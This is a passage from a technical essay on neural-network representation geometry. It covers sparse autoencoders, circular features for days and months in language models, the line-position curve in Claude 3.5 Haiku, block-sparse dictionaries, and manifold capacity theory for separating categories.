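Fourth, the SAE's dictionary may not match the network's features, which can raise or lower the count of active latents. Bhalla and colleagues describe conditions under which a few latents jointly span the flat space that contains a curved concept. A circle then takes two active latents at a typical point, although it is one-dimensional. If all 64 active latents came in such pairs, the local dimension would be 32. An SAE can also tile the circle with many latents that each cover a short stretch, so one active latent may represent a feature that needs two axes. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that tiling can slightly reduce an SAE's training loss, though the SAE may learn fewer rare features as a result.

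An SAE can also miss variation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an activation vector with one stable component and random variation spread over many other directions. Suppose the variation has a total variance of 1, spread equally over 100 directions. Its typical size along each direction is 0.1, so a latent with a threshold of 0.3 is active only about once in 700 inputs. The SAE would usually have a single active latent, even though the local dimension is 100. If trained layers contain much variation of this kind, the true gap between *k* and the measured dimension is larger than one would estimate from the latents.

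Some measurements are consistent with many low-dimensional pieces in a high-dimensional space. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found that subspaces fitted to local groups of activations explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single set of principal components. The improvement is modest, and a smoothly curved surface would also produce one. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that in most of the language models it examines, the TwoNN estimate falls with depth while effective rank, a measure of how many straight axes the activations use, rises. This is compatible with the derivation, because later layers could have fewer graded features active on each input and still spread them over more axes. The result also counts against Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that intrinsic dimension estimates mostly track the spread of variance, at least as a general rule.

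## Concepts that occupy a curve or a surface

A single direction suits a concept that varies in strength. The day of the week has seven values instead, and a sentence about Thursday doesn't contain more of the concept than a sentence about Monday. A layer has to arrange its activation vectors to keep these values apart. The number of dimensions this takes depends on how far apart neighbouring values have to be and on what the next layer computes from them.

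### Storing one concept with many values

Values can be represented by giving each one its own direction, at right angles to all the others. This takes seven dimensions for the days of the week, and 150 for a character's position in a line of up to 150 characters. All the values are then equally far apart, so the geometry doesn't reflect that Tuesday follows Monday. Placing the values in order along a straight line takes only one dimension. A circle takes two, but it suits the days better because it puts Sunday next to Monday.

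A curve can also bend through more axes. The last row of the table uses a shorter version of the winding curve described earlier. It turns once in one pair of axes, twice in a second and three times in a third, and its circles are all the same size. No vector in the table is longer than 1, and the gap is the distance between neighbouring values. For simplicity, the 150 positions form a loop in the rows with circles.

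| Arrangement | Dimensions, 7 days | Gap, 7 days | Dimensions, 150 positions | Gap, 150 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per value | 7 | 1.41 | 150 | 1.41 |
| Line | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three circles | 6 | 1.53 | 6 | 0.090 |

With three circles, all seven days are equally far apart, so the distances again don't reflect calendar order. For the 150 positions, the extra axes mainly reduce the effect of noise. An error of 0.05 in the activation vector shifts the reading by nearly four positions on the line, about one on the circle and about half a position on the three circles.

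A longer line would have wider gaps between positions, but it would work poorly in a transformer. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the last position would need a far longer vector than the first. The model also normalises the length of its vectors, which would bring the positions closer together again.

Winding the curve faster also widens the gaps. If the three circles turn 1, 5 and 25 times instead of 1, 2 and 3, the gap between neighbouring positions grows to 0.59. But positions 30 apart now coincide on two of the three circles, so the distance between them is only 0.68. Position 42 is then almost as close to 72 as to 43. In few dimensions, a curve that separates nearby values well has to bring some distant values close together.

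Bending also lets the next layer compute more functions of a concept with a weighted sum. If the days of the week lie on a circle, any weighted sum of the two coordinates rises once and falls once over the week. Such a sum can pick out the weekend, but not rubbish collections on Mondays and Thursdays, because it would have to rise twice. Adding a second circle, which the days go around twice a week, makes this possible. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley make the same point with polynomials in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025). If a concept's value lies between 0 and 1, a curve through *q* + 2 dimensions lets weighted sums compute every polynomial of degree *q*. They suggest that this is why networks use more dimensions for a concept than its shape seems to require.

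### Days and months on a circle

The best-known examples in language models come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. To decide when two dimensions belong to one feature instead of two, they call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values.

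"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible multi-dimensional features by grouping the dictionary directions of SAEs by similarity and examining what each group reconstructed. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked in the top 30 on a score for irreducibility, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. Its radius depended on the first component, which measured how strongly the concept was present, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

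A circle in the activations need not play any part in the model's computation, so Engels and colleagues tested this with calendar arithmetic. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then changed the activation at the word "Monday" in three steps:

1. Fit a circle to the days, within the five principal components that vary most.
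2. Replace the point for Monday with the point for another day.
3. Set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as effectively as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than copying all five components. When they varied the angle and the radius separately in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that both models use the circle for these questions. GPT-2 has similar circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

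Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had found so few interpretable features of this kind. They searched mostly in two-dimensional slices, so they could have missed shapes that need more than two dimensions.

### Seven points or a continuous circle?

These circles prompted Chris Olah at Anthropic to argue in 2024 that a linear representation can include multi-dimensional features, as long as they add together and scale in strength. Scaling requires each point on the manifold to lie on its own ray from the origin (after subtracting any constant offset), and weakening the feature shrinks the whole manifold towards that origin. Distance along a ray represents the feature's strength, so a different meaning requires a different angle.

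Each ray has a fixed meaning, so a linear readout can still find a direction for "Tuesday". But a continuous circle has infinitely many rays, and none of them is special. Olah suggests that continuity would be a reason to call the circle one feature instead of a collection of many. For example, if the vector for midnight on Tuesday lay between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single feature.

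Engels and colleagues had seen something similar in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that these shifts encode the time of day. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vector about as far as clock times did.

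They then changed the vector for the day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size outside the plane of the circle, along the direction that separates early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day mostly along directions outside that plane.

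Prompts that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between days either. Their vectors were close to one of the two days but nearer the centre of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle at constant speed in layer 2, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. The same movement in layer 28, close to the output, had smoother effects, which may explain why other steering experiments found gradual change.

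On this evidence, the days are better described as seven features in a useful arrangement than as one continuous variable. Part of the staircase effect comes from the model's tendency to predict the names of days, although a weaker version remains without them. Days are also unusually discrete, and these tests haven't yet covered colours or temperatures, which may well vary continuously.

### A curve for 150 positions

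Gurnee and colleagues studied a concept with many more values, the number of characters so far in the current line. A model needs this count to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Its input contains only tokens, so it has to add up their lengths. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks well for line widths from 15 to 150 characters.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among them. Yet a weighted sum of the activations after the first layer explains 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). A linear readout can therefore be very accurate even when the values do not lie on a line.

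In a dictionary of 10 million features, produced by a method related to SAEs, ten features covered the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths indicated where the count lay between them. The same piece of the model can therefore be counted as one concept, six dimensions, ten dictionary features or 150 values. Even the 150 values are not cleanly separate, since readouts of the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters.

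Two interventions showed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them greatly worsened its predictions where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The other intervention used a line that already had 42 characters, where the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions.

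Because the curve winds, it has the drawback described earlier. The vector for one count resembles those for nearby counts, points somewhat away from those further off, and resembles still more distant ones again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples by taking 150 points on a loop, each similar only to its neighbours, and using principal components to fit them into five dimensions as faithfully as possible. In this sense, the rippled curve is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the values distinct. However, the calculation assumes a particular pattern of similarities and does not show that the curve is best for predicting text.

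Extra dimensions also help the model compare two quantities. Line width has its own curve, and the model has to detect when the count approaches the width. An attention head, a component that compares vectors from different tokens, rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between the two curves from about 0.25 to nearly 1. If each quantity were a single number, the same operation would multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where the two nearly match.

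Shorter ranges take fewer dimensions. For the number of characters remaining, restricted to values below 40, two components accounted for 92% of the variance.

### Distance along the curve

If a curve winds through extra axes, the straight-line distance between two points is a poor measure of how different their values are. Modell and colleagues show that distance along the curve can still be meaningful. They assume that a concept's values correspond continuously and one-to-one to unit-length activation directions. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine between two directions is a smooth function *g* of the squared difference *d*² between the values, and that *g* falls from 1 as *d* grows.

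The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. When their values differ by a small *d*, this is approximately −2*g*′(0)*d*², where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* at zero. Changing the value by *d* therefore moves the vector by about √(−2*g*′(0)) times *d*. This factor is the same everywhere, so when the small steps are added up, length along the curve is proportional to difference in value, however much the curve bends.

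Modell and colleagues looked for such curves in OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional text embeddings of colour names and calendar dates, and in GPT-2's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999. The order of the years along their curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the true order. They also found that the day and month circles in Mistral 7B bend through a third axis, which a two-dimensional plot hides. These results support the theory more strongly for concepts with a clear natural distance between values, such as years, than for concepts such as colour, where the researchers had to choose a measure of difference.

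### Superposition with curves and surfaces

A layer represents many such concepts at once, so the rule that an activation vector is a sum of scaled directions needs a more general form:

h = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + …, summing over the active concepts,

where zᵢ is the value of concept *i* and gᵢ(zᵢ) is the corresponding point on its manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this an additive mixture of manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, it reduces to the original rule.

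Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces can grow exponentially with width, but the number they can guarantee falls sharply when each concept needs more than one dimension. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, choosing directions with random signs guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷ single directions with overlaps of at most 0.2. Their method of combining directions into planes, applied to the same guarantee, gives only about 600 planes.

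That figure is surely far too low. It assumes the worst case, in which all the small overlaps between two planes add up, whereas in random planes they partly cancel. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions typically have a largest overlap of about 0.028, not much more than the 0.016 for two random lines. Engels and colleagues also give an upper limit, and the gap between it and the guarantee is exponentially large.

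The number of concepts a decoder can recover is more informative. The counting argument behind compressed sensing extends to concepts that each occupy *b* dimensions, and gives a sufficient width of order

*k* ln(*n*/*k*) + *kb*.

The first term is the number of dimensions needed to identify the *k* active concepts, and the second is the number needed to represent their values. With a million concepts and 50 active at once, the total, leaving out constants, is about 545 for one-dimensional concepts and 695 for four-dimensional ones, so the number of concepts per dimension falls by only about a fifth. If the four axes of each concept were separate features that became active independently, the formula would give about 2,200. Axes that are always active together need far fewer dimensions because the decoder has to identify the group only once.

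The character curve fits 150 positions into six dimensions, or 25 per dimension. This is possible because only one position applies at a time, even though the model must represent some position on almost every token of such text. Counting every position as a separate feature would make the layer seem far more crowded than counting only "position in the line".

### How sparse autoencoders split a manifold

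Each latent in an ordinary SAE has one direction, so the SAE has to build a curve from straight pieces. If only one latent can be active for each point on a circle, and the error must be at most a tenth of the radius, each latent covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees and the full circle takes 32 latents. If two can be active at once, four latents can reconstruct the circle exactly, one for each direction along the two axes.

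Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version of this. If a concept varies richly over *b* dimensions but at most *q* latents can be active for it, with *q* less than *b*, the number of latents must grow at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((*b* − *q*)/*q*),

where ε is the allowed error as a fraction of the vector's length. For a four-dimensional concept with one active latent, cutting the error to a tenth takes on the order of a thousand times as many latents.

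Splitting can happen even when enough latents can be active together. Many SAEs keep their codes sparse by penalising the sum of the coefficients. A point of length 1 halfway between two axes needs a coefficient of 0.71 on each axis, or 1.41 in total, but a latent pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that adding a direction between the axes always lowers the best achievable loss under this penalty, unless the penalty is too large. The proof does not cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active. In an SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that responded selectively to the names of the twelve months.

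*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* estimates how many rarer features an SAE misses because of splitting. It treats training as a problem of allocating latents. The *i*-th most common feature appears with a probability proportional to *i*^(−(1 + α)), and giving it *N*ᵢ latents reduces its loss in proportion to *N*ᵢ^(−β). If β is at least as large as α, the number of features found grows in step with the number of latents. If β is smaller, an SAE with *N* latents finds a number proportional to only

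*N*^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE with a hundred times as many latents finds about 29 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million found only 3 million features. Real SAEs may not scale this poorly. When the points on a toy manifold also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping. Nobody knows the values of α and β for a language model.

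Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small fixed set of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the same set is active everywhere on it.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different parts of the manifold, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents are active together, and no small set is enough.

They produced all three in artificial 128-dimensional data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE captured the shapes best when it kept about four latents active. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

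Tests of five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active latents, found mostly dilution. For each concept, the tests selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold these reconstructed. Accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active once per decade, according to the last digit, while others followed the decade itself. Neither kind corresponds to a single year or to the whole concept of a year.

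To reassemble a manifold split across several latents, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions. This works when neighbouring latents cover neighbouring parts of a circle, but it can miss latents that jointly span a plane, because those may be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues estimated how strongly each latent's activity predicts another's after accounting for all the other latents. In a small test on days, colours and temperatures, this separated the three concepts, while grouping by direction did not. Their method also revealed an apparent manifold for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still regard such regrouping as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the groups.

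### Dictionaries made of blocks

A more direct solution is to build a dictionary from subspaces. A block-sparse featurizer divides its code into blocks of several coefficients each, keeps the few blocks with the largest norms, and sets the rest to zero. The coefficients in an active block can take any value, including negative ones. Sparsity then limits how many concepts are active, without penalising a concept for having several dimensions.

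Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested three versions of their method on sums of known lines and curved shapes. The matching blocks reconstructed 93–97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The data satisfied the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works under those assumptions but leaves open whether trained networks satisfy them.

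In real vision models, the researchers can judge the blocks only indirectly. InceptionV1 has a well-known family of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and one block represented all the angles together. Some of its components repeated once per full turn and others twice or more, like the circles of different speeds in the table. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that 32,000 blocks in the model DINOv3 used between two and four dimensions on average, although each could use up to 16.

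They conclude that most concepts in such models are multidimensional. The measurement is valuable but probably makes the evidence for that conclusion look stronger than it is, because a block can also collect separate features that often occur together. A low number of dimensions doesn't rule this out.

Dalili and Mahdavi tried a similar method on GPT-2, with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 groups active at a time. They compared it with ordinary SAEs that had the same total of 24,576 directions. For ten families of concepts, such as countries and colours, they used the best single group, or up to six ordinary latents, to predict which member of the family appeared in the text. Predictions from the group were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE. The groups also reduced absorption, in which a concept's main latent does not activate on some examples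 because other latents represent them. On a test with the first letters of words, complete absorption fell from 21.4% to 8.7%.

The groups reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs did. On a scale where 100% means no loss of predictive accuracy and 0% means the accuracy left after deleting the activations, the groups scored 98.7% and the ordinary SAEs 99.6–99.7%, so the groups lost at least three times as much. It was also harder to predict from a short description when a group would be active. In Mistral 7B, however, the groups worked well for steering. Removing one group's subspace cut the probability of a month's name from 86.1% to 40.9% where a month was likely, and adding a vector from that subspace raised it from 5.6% to 78.7% where a month was unlikely.

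### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Even a dictionary of blocks assumes that a layer has one correct list of parts. Lucius Bushnaq, who also worked on the block-sparse study, gives an example of a layer with no such list. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, with one axis for each of 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a particular mixture of the attributes. The animal directions are close to random, so two of them typically overlap by about 1/√50, or 0.14, and a linear readout can detect any one animal fairly well.

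Later parts of the model use both the animal directions and the attribute directions. One circuit reads the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Another reads the furriness direction to predict whether an animal might affect someone with an allergy. The size direction may also represent the size of houses and economies. By this account the model uses 1,050 features, all one-dimensional and linearly readable.

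No dictionary can have all 1,050 values as its coefficients. The activation vector for an elephant is 1 times the elephant direction, and it is also the sum of the attribute directions, each multiplied by the elephant's value for that attribute. Adding the two together gives a vector twice as long as the real one. Halving every coefficient corrects the length, but then no coefficient equals the value that a circuit reads. A circuit that detects elephants would appear to get half of its input from the elephant entry and half from 50 attribute entries.

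If the dictionary lists only the animals, the allergy circuit connects to up to 1,000 entries, and if it lists only the attributes, the elephant circuit connects to 50. Each choice makes some circuits look simple and others complicated. The subspace has 50 dimensions either way, but the dictionary has 1,000 entries in the first case and 50 in the second.

Some readers objected that the attributes are the real features and the animals are just common combinations of them. An elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes would have identical vectors. On this view, a genuine elephant feature would need its own direction, separate from the attributes, so that the model could represent a tiny, pink, furry elephant. Listing animals in a dictionary would be the same mistake as listing "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

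Bushnaq agrees that the model cannot give an elephant an arbitrary set of attributes, but replies that random directions in 50 dimensions couldn't do so either, since only about √50, or seven, features can be active before interference becomes serious. The model could still represent a tiny elephant by adding some of the "tiny" direction to the elephant one, with reading errors of around 0.14. He also argues that attributes aren't necessarily the right units for explaining the model just because the animals can be built from them. Every feature can also be built from a layer's neurons, and that alone doesn't make neurons the best description.

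The two sides use different standards for what counts as a feature. There are 50 features if they are the things that can vary independently, and 1,050 if they are the directions that later circuits read. The second standard seems better for explaining what a model does, but it requires knowing the circuits. Bushnaq suggests finding the circuits first, by splitting the model's weights into simple parts and looking at which directions each part reads and writes. In the example, that would uncover both the animals and the attributes. But the example is hypothetical, and it is not yet known how often trained networks share a subspace this way.

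## How many categories a layer can separate

The disagreement over Bushnaq's animals is about what to count as a feature. Counting categories instead avoids it. The activation vectors for all pictures of elephants form a cloud, called the object manifold for elephants, and pictures of rabbits form another. Suppose a layer has *P* such clouds, and we label each one plus or minus by tossing a coin. A linear classifier uses the sign of a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. It succeeds if the sum is positive for every vector in the plus clouds and negative for every vector in the minus clouds.

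Suitable weights are easy to find when there are only a few clouds, but with too many clouds they no longer exist. The manifold capacity is the largest number of clouds per dimension, *P*/*m*, at which suitable weights still usually exist. The labels are random so that the capacity does not depend on which groupings someone finds natural.

### Two points per dimension

If every picture of an elephant produced the same vector, the cloud would be a single point. Thomas Cover's 1965 result, which also limits associative memories, applies to this case. For *P* points in *m* dimensions, in no special arrangement, let C(*P*, *m*) be the number of labelings that a classifier with a flat boundary through the origin can achieve.

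When we add a point, every achievable labelling of the old points remains achievable with at least one label for the new one. Both labels are possible if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this is possible for C(*P*, *m* − 1) labellings. Therefore

C(*P* + 1, *m*) = C(*P*, *m*) + C(*P*, *m* − 1).

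Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, so the achievable share of all 2^*P* labellings is the chance of getting fewer than *m* heads in *P* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. In 1,000 dimensions, every labelling is achievable for up to 1,000 points. The share is about 99% for 1,900 points, exactly half for 2,000 and about 1.5% for 2,100. The capacity for single points is therefore 2 per dimension.

### Categories that fill a subspace

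At the opposite extreme, each category extends without limit in *D* directions of its own. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, derived the capacity for this case from Cover's. If the classifier's weighted sum changes at all along one of these directions, it eventually changes sign, and part of the category ends up on the wrong side. The weights must therefore be orthogonal to all *D* directions of all *P* categories. That leaves *m* − *PD* dimensions, in which each category shrinks to a single point. Cover's limit for the remaining dimensions is *P* = 2(*m* − *PD*), which gives

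*P* = 2*m* / (1 + 2*D*).

In 1,000 dimensions, this allows 2,000 single points, 667 lines, about 95 categories of dimension 10, or about 10 of dimension 100. With 95 categories of dimension 10, the classifier must be insensitive to variation within categories along 950 dimensions, which leaves 50 for telling the categories apart.

The formula assumes that each category varies in its own directions. If all the categories varied in the same 10 directions, perhaps because a change of lighting affects every picture in the same way, the classifier would only have to ignore those 10. The limit would then be 2 × (1,000 − 10) = 1,980 categories instead of 95.

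### Effective radius and dimension

A real category forms a cloud of activations, which is larger than a point but, unlike a subspace, doesn't extend forever. Chung and colleagues developed a theory for clouds of any shape, assuming a wide layer and random positions and orientations. The theory uses the classifier whose boundary is farthest from the nearest clouds. This classifier's weights are a signed sum of one vector per cloud, called the cloud's anchor point, though some clouds contribute nothing. An anchor point lies either in the cloud or between its points. Its position depends on the other clouds and the labels, so each cloud has a distribution of anchor points.

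One can compute the capacity from a single cloud in four steps:

1. Draw a random vector with a normally distributed entry for each of the cloud's *D* directions and one more for the direction from the origin to its centre. This vector represents the pull of all the other clouds on the classifier.
2. Find the smallest change to the vector that puts the whole cloud on the correct side of the boundary.
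3. Record the anchor point, which is the point of the cloud (or between its points) that the change is aligned with.
4. Repeat this many times and average the squared length of the change. The average is *m*/*P* at capacity.

Both extremes follow from this recipe. For a single point, the vector has one entry, which needs no change if it is positive and must rise to zero if it is negative. The square of a standard normal number averages 1, and half the draws need a change, so the average squared change is 1/2 and the capacity is 2. For an endless subspace, the other *D* entries must also become zero, which adds *D* to the average and gives the formula above.

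The anchor points also define two measures of a cloud's shape. The effective radius *R* is their typical distance from the cloud's centre, divided by the distance from the centre to the origin. For the effective dimension, one takes the part of each random vector that lies in the cloud's own *D* directions, measures its length along the line from the centre to the anchor point, and averages the squares. When the effective dimension is above about 5 and the clouds are not very small,

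*P*/*m* ≈ (1 + 1/*R*²) / (effective dimension).

Halving the effective dimension doubles the capacity, since the classifier has to tolerate less variation. Shrinking the radius from 1 to 0.5 multiplies capacity by about 2.5. The radius matters more in high dimensions, because a cloud behaves almost like a single point only if *R* is well below 1 divided by the square root of its effective dimension, or 0.1 for a dimension of 100.

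The effective dimension is neither the intrinsic nor the linear dimension:

| Shape of the category | Intrinsic dimension | Straight axes needed | Effective dimension when small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Closed curve winding equally through 20 axes | 1 | 20 | about 6 |
| 200 points, one at each end of 100 axes | 0 | 100 | about 9 |
| Ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 a tenth as long | 200 | 200 | 14 |

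Intrinsic dimension describes movement within a small neighbourhood, but a classifier must put the whole cloud on one side, including its most distant points. For the 200 points, the anchor point is the one the random vector pushes hardest towards the wrong side, so only the largest of the vector's 100 entries matters. Its square is roughly 2 ln 100, or 9.2. The winding curve follows a similar rule.

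The last column is for small clouds because effective dimension also depends on size. If any of these shapes is enlarged around a fixed centre, its effective dimension eventually rises to the number of straight axes. Chung and colleagues tested an ellipsoid with the proportions of one ImageNet category in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image network. Its linear dimension was 1,023. Its effective dimension was about 15 when the ellipsoid was small and rose rapidly as they enlarged it. Moving a category's centre away from the origin therefore makes the category easier to separate, although its intrinsic and linear dimensions stay the same.

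### Image networks

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For AlexNet, they used the highest-scoring tenth of the images in each of 50 ImageNet categories. The average effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last. The radius fell from above 1.4 in the raw pixels to 0.8.

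Putting these rounded values into the formula shows how much each change matters in a layer of 1,000 dimensions:

| Effective dimension | Effective radius | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.4 | 19 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 76 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 128 |

The fall in dimension accounts for most of the gain in capacity. Cohen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by replacing the real clouds with balls. When the balls had the measured dimension but kept the radius from the pixels, capacity in the last layers was still about 55% of its full value. However, the dimension rose in some intermediate layers.

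Controls showed that the improvement came from training. It was very small in a network with random weights, and it vanished when the researchers shuffled images between categories. A shuffled category of *M* unrelated vectors is as hard to separate as *M* individual points, so its capacity is 2/*M*. The capacity for real categories was no higher than this baseline at the pixels, but about ten times higher in the last layers.

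The original theory assumed unrelated clouds. Cohen and colleagues extended it to correlated ones and found that training also makes the directions of the category centres less alike. Similar centres lower the capacity for random labels, although they can help with a particular grouping, such as separating animals from vehicles. Sharing directions of variation had little effect on the capacity of these networks. In the extreme case, however, such sharing raised the limit from 95 to 1,980, so the statement in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) that it lowers capacity cannot be a general rule.

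### Learning, transfer and language models

A trained network usually has far fewer categories than its layers could separate, so researchers reduce the number of dimensions instead of adding categories. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) project the clouds onto fewer and fewer random directions until about half of the random labellings fail, and define capacity as *P* divided by the number of directions at that point. They trained some image networks in a way that barely altered the hidden layers and others in a way that taught those layers features suited to the task. Accuracy rose in both cases, but the increase in capacity tracked how much the hidden layers had learned.

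Because the directions are random, capacity measures how easy the categories are to separate on average. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* points out that it does not measure how well the best decoder with access to every neuron would perform.

Higher capacity isn't always better. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained many image networks on one set of categories, then tested how well a linear classifier could distinguish new categories using each network's last hidden layer. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original categories differed markedly on the new ones, and those whose original categories had a low effective dimension tended to do worse. They also compared older and newer versions of 20 published architectures, where the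 newer version was more accurate on the original categories. The older version did better on new categories when it had a higher effective dimension and a higher value on a related measure. This evidence is correlational, but variation that doesn't help tell dogs from cats could plausibly help with another task.

In language models, capacity can be high even when the answers are wrong. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, asked a model to sort sentences into joy, sadness, fear, anger and surprise, giving it either an instruction or solved examples. The examples produced a higher capacity in the last token's vectors than the instruction did, even when there were too few examples to match the instruction's accuracy. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which five they chose, while capacity in the final layer hardly changed.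 Since the categories remained about equally separable, the failures seem to come from how the model turns its final vectors into words.

Conversely, capacity can be low even when a classifier can still find the information. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had the model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning work through 256 nested logical expressions, writing out 31 intermediate results for each. For each result, they divided the activation vectors into two clouds, one for expressions where it was true and one for those where it was false. Capacity peaked just before the model wrote the result and then fell almost to the level expected by chance, but a trained classifier could still read the result with over 90% accuracy during the next two steps. Capacity rose again when a later step needed the result.

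Chun and colleagues interpret the fall as the model clearing room for the next computation. That is plausible, but the fall doesn't show that room was scarce. Each token has its own vector, and attention can retrieve a result from an earlier token, so the result may not need to stay easily separable in later vectors. The tasks also had a fixed structure, and the pattern might differ for other kinds of reasoning.

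*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory to quantities such as size or position. Each cloud has a number instead of a plus or minus, and a weighted sum must reproduce that number to within a tolerance. For ball-shaped clouds, capacity again falls as their dimension rises.

### When few categories are positive

Coin-toss labels make half of the categories positive, whereas in recognising elephants among 1,000 kinds of object, only one category in 1,000 is positive. This sparsity of labels is distinct from the sparsity of features and of neurons. Let *f* be the share of categories with a positive label. The same problem arises for an output neuron in an associative memory, where *f* is the neuron's coding level.

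Sparse labels help because the classifier can use a threshold *b* instead of zero. In the four-step recipe, a positive point's entry must now reach *b*, which costs about *b*² on average. A negative point costs something only if its entry happens to exceed *b*, which is rare when *b* is large. For single points, the total is roughly

*m*/*P* ≈ *f b*² + e^(−*b*²/2).

A higher threshold makes each positive point harder to classify correctly but nearly all the negative ones trivial, which increases capacity when few points are positive. The best threshold is about √(2 ln(1/*f*)). For very small *f*, it gives a capacity of about 1/(2*f* ln(1/*f*)), the same as in associative memories. At *f* = 1%, the full calculation without these approximations gives about 19 points per dimension, compared with 2 for balanced labels.

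Sparse labels also increase the number of whole categories a layer can separate, provided the categories are not too large. For balls of dimension 10 and radius 1 in a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the theory gives about 180 categories with balanced labels and roughly 3,000 when 1% are positive. But the threshold must lie beyond the negative clouds, so it rises in proportion to their radius, and the capacity used by the positive clouds rises as *fR*². Chung and colleagues found that the gain depends mainly on *f*(1 + *R*²) and is large only while this is well below 1. At *f* = 1%, most of the gain disappears by a radius of about 10. For still larger clouds, the capacity approaches one category per *D* dimensions regardless of label sparsity, where *D* is the linear dimension of each cloud.

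### Categories and features

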